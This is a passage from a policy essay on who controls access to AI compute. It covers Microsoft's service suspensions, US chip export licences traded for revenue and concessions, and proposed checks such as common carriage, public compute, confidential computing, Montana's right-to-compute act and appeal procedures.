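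Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, shortly before the hearing, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). The company said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing the matter with the EU. The court closed the case because Nayara had its services back, without deciding whether Microsoft had the right to suspend them. It told Nayara it could return if the problem recurred. Nayara had to reduce its refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

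Although the case did not involve AI chips, it shows how a government can use a supplier to exert influence outside its jurisdiction. The EU has no authority over a refinery in Gujarat, but its sanctions bind Microsoft's European business, which Nayara's complaint did not mention. India also had some leverage because Nayara bought the services from a Microsoft subsidiary in India and could take the dispute to an Indian court.

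In the third case, President Trump ordered sanctions on 6 February 2025 against Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Quell (2025), in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, reported for the Associated Press in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Her sources were members of the court's staff, and Microsoft did not respond to her request for comment.

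In June Smith denied that Microsoft had stopped or suspended its services to the court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that he said the company had stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Microsoft later asked a committee of the British Parliament to correct evidence it had given about the affair. The company says the court decided who had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

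These accounts are partly compatible, since Khan could have lost his account while the court as a whole kept its services. The two sides disagree about who decided to disconnect him. If the court disconnected him to protect its contract with an American supplier, the sanctions worked without Microsoft having to refuse service.

A customer may also do what it thinks its supplier wants before there is any dispute. Suppose an Indonesian company would lose $20 million if it had to move to another cloud company at short notice. If it thinks a certain client adds a 5 per cent chance that its supplier will drop it, the expected loss is $1 million, so it will turn that client away unless the contract is worth more than that. This effect is hard to measure because nobody has threatened the company and there is no record of a refusal. It is larger when moving costs more and when the rules leave customers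 unsure what is allowed.

### Attaching other demands to chip access

The US government controls exports of AI chips for national security, but it has also traded access to them for money and concessions. In August 2025 the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. When President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December, he raised the government's share to 25 per cent.

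By April 2026 the US government was charging a 25 per cent tariff on Nvidia H200s bound for China, according to Chatham House. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the chips come from Taiwan and have to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can tax them as imports. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for its quarter to October 2026, it would have raised about $600 million.

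The payment gives the government a reason to approve more sales, which works against the security purpose of the control, and it does not make a chip less useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory. A licensing office that wanted fewer sales could approve fewer, which weakens the case for the tariff as a way to make American chips more expensive in China.

The US government has also used the controls in trade talks. It began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described the H20 as a negotiating chip in talks with China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its release to Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets. By their account, the government had exchanged a security control for a trade concession, though they may have exaggerated how deliberate this was, since Nvidia had also lobbied hard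 for the change.

The United States has also made demands of its allies. When the White House announced an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, it said the country had committed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centres and the cloud services in them.

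That condition would have given the United States authority over the operator as well as the chip supply, leaving the ally in control of only the territory. The security rationale is that American operators are easier to supervise and probably less likely to let chips disappear. The condition would also have brought American cloud companies a lot of business. The government did not make it a general rule, and in November 2025 it allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips themselves. The remote-access rule of November 2026 keeps a milder preference for American companies. Their data centres in Malaysia and four other countries can avoid a licence requirement that local ones face.

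These cases support the argument from the holder better than Microsoft's do. The government already had the power to refuse chips, for a reason many people accept, and then used that power to get other things it wanted. Nothing in the chip controls prevented this, because an official who can grant exceptions can ask for something in return.

Using such power gives others a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman note that Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables led Germany to develop wireless communication before the First World War. Chatham House argues that American unpredictability gives middle-sized powers good reason to avoid relying on AI systems they do not control. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty with different requirements for European ownership, according to Tech Policy Press's *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*.

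Governments are slow to escape dependence on foreign suppliers, though. American companies now sell them "sovereign" clouds and AI systems. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products can increase a country's control over its infrastructure and data, but often change the form of its dependence on the supplier rather than end it. A government that buys one may control the data center and its data but still depend on Nvidia for new chips.

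### Does the technology dictate the politics?

Some critics think the technology itself is the source of the problem. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether machines can embody forms of power. One of his examples was a set of low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses was said to have built to stop buses from carrying poor and Black New Yorkers to the beach. Historians have since disputed the story, but it remains true that a design can settle a political matter long after the designer has gone.

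Winner also discussed technologies that seem to require a certain kind of politics whatever their design. He thought a state with atomic bombs has to keep them under strict central command. He thought some other technologies suit one political arrangement but do not require it. Supporters of solar power, for instance, considered it more compatible with a decentralised society than coal or nuclear power.

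The history of export controls does not support the strong thesis as applied to compute, which is that scarce chips and huge data centres inevitably produce central control over users. In January 2026, the US government went from refusing nearly all sales of the H200 to China to approving some, although the chip itself had not changed. Farrell and Newman's comparison of SWIFT with the internet supports the same conclusion, because the United States had hubs it could use in both cases but different powers over them.

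The weak thesis, which is much harder to deny, is that someone has to decide who uses the machines, and that their technical form makes some decisions easier than others. Two customers cannot use the same chip-hour, so a data centre needs some way to choose between them, even if only a price or a queue. The owner could be a company, a ministry or a cooperative of users such as SWIFT. But any owner can end a rental far more easily than it can take back a chip it has sold, so refusing a particular user becomes easier as more developers rent.

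The available hardware also influences what people build, even when nobody refuses them access. Sara Hooker argues that research ideas can succeed because they suit the machines of the day, which she calls a "hardware lottery". Vipra and Myers West (2023) draw on this idea in *Computational Power and AI*, a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They add that cloud companies have spent so much on chips that they have a strong interest in keeping AI large and expensive. This is a political effect in Winner's sense, though it comes from investment decisions as much as from the chips.

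### Fear of the state and fear of the owners

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build them. People with full access to a model can do far more with it than people who use it through a company's website. In his view, a government that restricts such models to keep them from dangerous people therefore gives those people a reason to seize control of them. He would regulate harmful applications and leave development open.

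Around the same time, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute objected to Microsoft's proposal to license powerful models and the data centres that run them. He expected large companies to gain influence over the licensing office and use it against smaller competitors. Neither critic was discussing the later American rules, but the sale of licences for a share of revenue is close to what they feared. Large companies can afford both such terms and the months of lobbying that produced them.

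Vipra and Myers West worry more about the owners of compute, arguing that their control affects who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. A start-up that needs a lot of compute usually has to make a deal with a company that may also compete with it. Even Microsoft was reportedly rationing its own hardware in 2023. The shortage has changed since then, but the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute grew between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

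In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Rutgers University law professor Goodman (2026) argues against private control of compute. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called for "superintelligence" to be widely distributed and warned that governments might gain too much power over individuals. Goodman replies that a few companies would still own the machines and decide how to divide the computing power among users. Meta promises to devote most of its computing power to people's own goals, but nobody outside the company could enforce that promise.

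Goodman writes that four companies, not including Meta, reportedly own more than 70 per cent of AI compute. Epoch AI's figure of 71 per cent for the end of 2025 includes Meta as a fifth company, so the other four probably own less than that unless their share has grown since. Her argument does not depend on this difference, but it is weaker because owning chips does not mean controlling every use of them. For example, a company that has rented a cluster to OpenAI under a long contract can't simply take the chips back for its own use.

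Howard and Thierer distrust the licensing office, and Goodman and the AI Now researchers distrust the owners, but both sides assume that whoever controls access will sometimes abuse it. They disagree mostly about whether competition restrains companies better than law restrains governments. Competition gave the Israeli unit an alternative to Microsoft, which was a bad outcome if Microsoft was right to act. A customer who needs tens of thousands of the newest chips has far fewer alternatives.

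### Can public rules make this power accountable?

Defenders of compute governance can reply that suppliers and governments have this power with or without new rules. Microsoft needed no chip regulation to disable a military unit's services, and the CLOUD Act took effect years before the first AI chip controls. If companies and governments will make such decisions anyway, a published law can at least establish who may make them, on what grounds and with what right of appeal, whereas Microsoft's terms of service are private rules that the company can rewrite.

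This is a good argument for rules that limit the people who hold the power, but a weaker defence of the rules the United States has adopted. Nayara got its dispute with a private supplier before a court within days. A Malaysian data centre that BIS refuses a licence would find that much harder, because the export statute exempts the agency from most judicial review. BIS publishes its thresholds, but an applicant can learn little about how to succeed from the agency's promise to consider each application individually.

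The defence also assumes that rules add no new power, which is true of only some rules. A duty on cloud companies to explain why they drop a customer would give the government little power it could use elsewhere. The remote-access rule, by contrast, lets American officials review contracts between foreign companies, although those officials had previously told exporters that the regulations did not cover such contracts.

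In the 1990s SWIFT refused to admit La Poste, the French postal service, because it was not a traditional bank. The European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its network to others. That made a private organisation more accountable to the institutions that needed it. But according to Farrell and Newman, it also led more of them to join and depend on SWIFT, so more of them were exposed when governments later began to use it for sanctions. A rule that guaranteed everyone access to the largest clouds could have the same result unless it also limited the orders that governments can give the cloud companies.

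## Legal and technical ways to keep owners out of users' affairs

Like SWIFT's duty to open its network, the measures that could limit power over compute each give only partial protection.

| Measure | Whom it protects | From what | Who enforces it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common carriage | Customers | The owner's choice of whom to serve | Regulators and courts | Owners must serve people they distrust |
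| Public compute | Researchers and others who cannot pay | Dependence on private owners | The body that runs it | Public money, and officials who pick projects |
| Confidential computing | Customers | The operator's view of their code and data | The hardware, and the companies that vouch for it | Some loss of speed |
| Right-to-compute laws | Owners and users | State and local restrictions | Courts | Broad safety limits become harder to pass |
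| Procedural safeguards | People whom officials refuse | Arbitrary decisions | The agency or a court | Delay |

### Common carriage

A common carrier must serve everyone who asks and treat similar customers alike. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) traces such duties back to the Roman Empire. In the United States, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge "reasonable and just" rates, publish them and stop favouring some customers over others. The Communications Act of 1934 applied similar rules to telephone companies. A telephone company had to connect callers on the same terms as anyone else, even if it disliked them or disapproved of their conversations.

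American regulators have never settled whether the principle covers newer networks. The Federal Communications Commission has repeatedly imposed and repealed net neutrality rules for broadband companies, and in 2025 a court rejected the legal basis for the latest version.

Goodman would extend the principle to compute. She draws on *Technologies of Freedom*, by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who wanted governments to leave electronic publishing alone but accepted that freedom to publish might require making network owners carry everyone. Goodman also wants compute owners to disclose how much capacity they control, who gets it and at what price. In 2023, Vipra and Myers West had already pointed to nondiscrimination rules as a historical way to limit monopolies over infrastructure.

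Ramzanali's proposal is the most detailed. His paper includes a draft bill that would forbid cloud companies to discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. The companies could not give their own businesses priority when chips are short, and would have to publish their policies on refusing service. The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, and an injured customer could sue for three times its losses. The bill makes some exceptions, but its definition of a "person" includes foreign companies, so a firm in Nayara's position might be able to sue in an American court.

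The bill would also bar cloud companies from owning businesses that develop or sell AI models. Amazon, for example, would have to give up either its cloud or much of its AI work. Cloud owners would then no longer compete with their customers, which would remove an important motive for mistreating them. The change would be very disruptive, although Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from a break-up. A smaller drawback is that the bill bans the free cloud credits that many start-ups use.

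The same worry applies to companies that sell access to models. Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to its Claude model after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Vanderbilt Law School describes a later proposal by Ramzanali and Rajan to make model providers, too, treat similar customers alike.

Unlike a telephone network, which can usually carry one more call, a data centre whose chips are all busy cannot take another large customer. If two unrelated developers both want the last 5,000 chips, the owner cannot serve both, even if it has a duty to. It would need a neutral way to choose, such as a queue or a higher published price, though a higher price would favour the richer developer.

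Common carriage also conflicts with rules that require the carrier to refuse certain customers. Ramzanali's bill would make BIS finish the KYC rule it proposed in 2024, without the duty to report large training runs. An airline can check passports and still carry everyone, so the KYC rule alone is compatible with the neutrality section. The conflict arises when the government requires the carrier to refuse customers based on the result of the check. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, a data centre could break the law by offering a retailer from Guangzhou the same 3,000 chips it offered a retailer from Seoul.

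A lawyer could say that the two retailers are not "similarly situated", because the law treats them differently. That removes the contradiction, but it means common carriage protects customers only from the owner's preferences. Ramzanali also proposes designating cloud computing as critical infrastructure, partly because officials could then allocate cloud capacity for defence. This would give the government more say over who gets compute.

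It is also unclear how neutrality would have affected Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military unit. If customers who conduct mass surveillance count as a separate class, Microsoft could have refused them all under a published policy. If a customer's purpose is irrelevant, as it was for telephone calls, Microsoft would have had to keep serving the unit until a government or court intervened.

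### Public compute

A government can also buy or rent computing power and give it to people who would otherwise depend on a commercial owner. Goodman mentions the National AI Research Resource, a US federal effort that combines government and commercial compute for researchers, and Empire AI, a similar project in New York State. These programmes exist because universities have fallen far behind industry in computing power. Vipra and Myers West reported in 2023 that the largest model built in academia had used 1 per cent of the compute of the largest industry model.

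Such programmes generally judge the purpose of projects. Researchers who want time on the pilot of the national resource, which the National Science Foundation opened in January 2024, submit proposals for review. The first call was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so even good projects on other subjects had to wait for later calls. Empire AI serves its member institutions and exists to support research in the public interest, so someone must also decide what qualifies.

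This is a milder form of control than an export licence, because officials say in advance what they want to support and a rejected applicant may still rent chips elsewhere. But if public machines became the only affordable ones, the reviewers would decide which research could happen.

The programmes also do not always remove the private owner. Vipra and Myers West objected that the original plan for the national resource would have amounted to one or a few contracts with large cloud companies. A researcher would then need both a public reviewer's approval and a cloud company's continued cooperation.

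Goodman suggests requiring large data centres to set aside "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, local governments and educational institutions to use as they like. She compares these to the channels that American cable companies had to reserve for public, educational and government use.

If an owner with 50,000 H100s had to set aside 1 per cent of them, and 200 organisations shared those 500 chips equally, each would get about 22,000 chip-hours a year. That is enough for some 300 jobs like the Berlin firm's three days of training on one chip, but far too little to train a frontier model. Nobody would have to review the jobs, though someone would still have to decide which organisations were eligible. If organisations needed larger shares, fewer of them could get one, and someone would probably have to compare their plans.

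### Confidential computing

Cloud customers ordinarily have to trust the operator, because their models and data are unencrypted in memory while the machine processes them. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep the operator from reading them there.

Suppose the Berlin firm wants to train a model on secret chemistry data, using a rented server with Intel processors and Nvidia's B200 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the protections such a server offers. The firm would use them roughly as follows.

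1. The operator starts a virtual machine, a self-contained share of the server, in confidential mode. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never has. The Nvidia chips start in a matching mode.
2. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it. The Nvidia chips sign reports about themselves.
3. The firm's own computer checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and Nvidia, and that the fingerprint matches the software the firm expected.
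4. If everything matches, the firm sends the key to its encrypted data over a connection that only the protected machine can read.
5. The machine decrypts the data and trains the model. Whatever passes between the processor and the chips, or from one chip to another, travels in encrypted form. The firm then collects the finished model over the same protected connection.

Asad and Grunseid measured how much slower jobs run with this protection by running each one on the same server, once with the protection and once without.

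| Job on B200 chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, with modified software | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Running a model with standard, unmodified software | 30–40% |

Protection doesn't slow the chips' calculations, but it does slow communication. Sending one instruction from the processor to a chip took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, the protected version took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one when the processor sent 181 instructions separately, but only 4 per cent longer when it sent them in one bundle. Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, all of which they must encrypt.

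Earlier chips have similar bottlenecks. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on Nvidia's H200, as on the H100, the slowdown is large for small inputs and shrinks as the chip gets more work to do at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that traced much of the H100's slowdown to moving data between the CPU and the GPU.

A cloud company with 1,000 protected chips would thus lose the equivalent of about 30 when running models in a good set-up, or 100 to 130 when training them. Most companies with valuable secrets could probably afford this. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers believe the protection is affordable. They also assumed the protection works and did not test whether an attacker could break it.

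If the protection works, it greatly reduces what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. A government that ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's protected work would get data that Microsoft could not read. The protection does not reduce the chokepoint effect, because the operator can still switch off the machine. It also would not have helped the Israeli unit much, since Microsoft acted without reading the unit's files.

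Customers also have to trust Intel and Nvidia instead of the operator, because those companies' signatures are the evidence that a machine is genuine. Both companies are American, so a Malaysian firm that distrusts the US government may find the protection less reassuring than a German firm that distrusts only the operator.

Confidential computing makes some rules on compute harder to enforce but doesn't affect others. The operator can still use its billing records to enforce a limit on size or a ban on certain customers. Asad and Grunseid found that energy use hardly changes, so a power meter still works too. But rules that rely on detailed profiling of jobs are harder to enforce, because Nvidia disables it in confidential mode to keep the profiler from leaking protected data.

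Confidential mode interferes most with rules about what compute is used for. A data centre in Osaka that serves a Guangzhou retailer under the exemption for recommender systems could not check whether the retailer's model ranks products or writes text. The retailer could show BIS the signed fingerprint of its software, but BIS would first have to examine the software, and the same program might do either job depending on the model loaded into it. A government that insists on knowing the purpose may therefore end up forbidding some customers to use confidential mode.

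### Right-to-compute laws

In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to give computing explicit legal protection. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that this is strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to a law.

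The act defines computational resources broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and cryptography. It defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres.

Another example is the act's rule on AI in critical infrastructure. If an AI system that makes important decisions controls all or part of such a facility, its deployers must write a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. They can write the policy after the system is in use, and a plan written under federal requirements is enough. An earlier draft by the Montana Legislature would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI. That draft recognised only public health and safety as compelling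 interests, so the final act gives the state more grounds for restricting computing but requires less of infrastructure companies.

Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) protects owning and using computers as parts of one liberty, so a Montana court would apply the same test to a limit on how many chips a person may own and to a limit on what the person may run on them. The act is in a chapter on state actions that affect private property, though the legislature also based it on freedom of expression.

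The test would probably favour limits on use over limits on computing capacity. Suppose a Montana county capped every data centre at 10,000 AI chips because it feared dangerous models. It would struggle to show that the cap was narrowly tailored, because the cap would also restrict harmless uses such as weather forecasting. A law against using AI to defraud people would pass the test much more easily. Barkley and Chinault, who promote such acts at the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, say that states should regulate harmful conduct, not computing capacity. Sastry and colleagues disagree in the case of the gravest risks.

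Barkley and Chinault's main worry is that a rule for the largest developers could become a precedent for smaller ones. They criticise California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have regulated models above a compute threshold, even though they accept that it targeted only the largest developers. They imagine a family needing special permission for a powerful home server. Their worry is close to Doctorow's, and it is reasonable if better algorithms eventually let small machines do what only data centres can do now. But all existing thresholds are far above what a home computer can reach.

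The act applies only to state and local government in Montana. It does not override federal law, so BIS can still refuse chip exports from Montana. It also does not stop a cloud company from dropping a customer.

Other states have been slow to follow. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* reports that New Hampshire's bill went to a study committee instead of becoming law. A proposed amendment to the state's constitution had already failed. Bills were pending in Ohio and South Carolina in the spring of 2026, according to Barkley and Chinault. Gizmodo reports that South Dakota also considered one and that Idaho's failed in committee. It adds that these bills appeared as large companies were rushing to build data centres, which would benefit from weaker local regulation.

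### Notice, appeal and review

Procedural safeguards let officials refuse compute but limit how they use that power. The usual ones are notice of a decision and its reasons, an appeal to someone independent, a narrow scope, and regular review of whether the rule is still needed. US export licensing offers some of these, mostly to the applicant.

BIS normally tells an applicant that it intends to deny a licence and gives some explanation, unless security prevents this. The applicant then has 20 days to respond and, if the licence is denied, 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security. The Under Secretary runs BIS, so the appeal stays within the agency, and the applicant can rarely take the case to court.

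Foreign customers are in an even weaker position. Only someone in the United States can apply for a licence to export from there, so a Malaysian data centre waiting for chips depends on its supplier to apply, answer objections and appeal. The supplier may prefer to sell the chips to someone else. A foreign operator can apply for itself if it wants to change how it uses chips it already has, but a Guangzhou retailer that rents those chips is not the applicant and may learn of a refusal only from the operator.

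The remote-access rule's threshold and its exemption for recommender systems make it narrower than a complete ban, but case-by-case review gives BIS wide discretion over the tenants the rule covers. The public could comment on the rule only after it took effect.

Regular review is the weakest point, because the thresholds have no expiry date. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. An expiry date would have forced an earlier decision, but a government expecting a long rivalry with China would worry that buyers might wait for the controls to lapse.

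Congress could give foreign buyers and tenants a right to notice and let an independent panel hear their appeals. The panel would need access to secret intelligence, and BIS would lose some speed and flexibility. The design of the rule would also affect how much a tenant had to reveal in an appeal. A tenant could use bills and company records to show that BIS had miscounted its chips or misidentified its parent company, but to argue that its work was harmless, it would have to show the panel what the work was.
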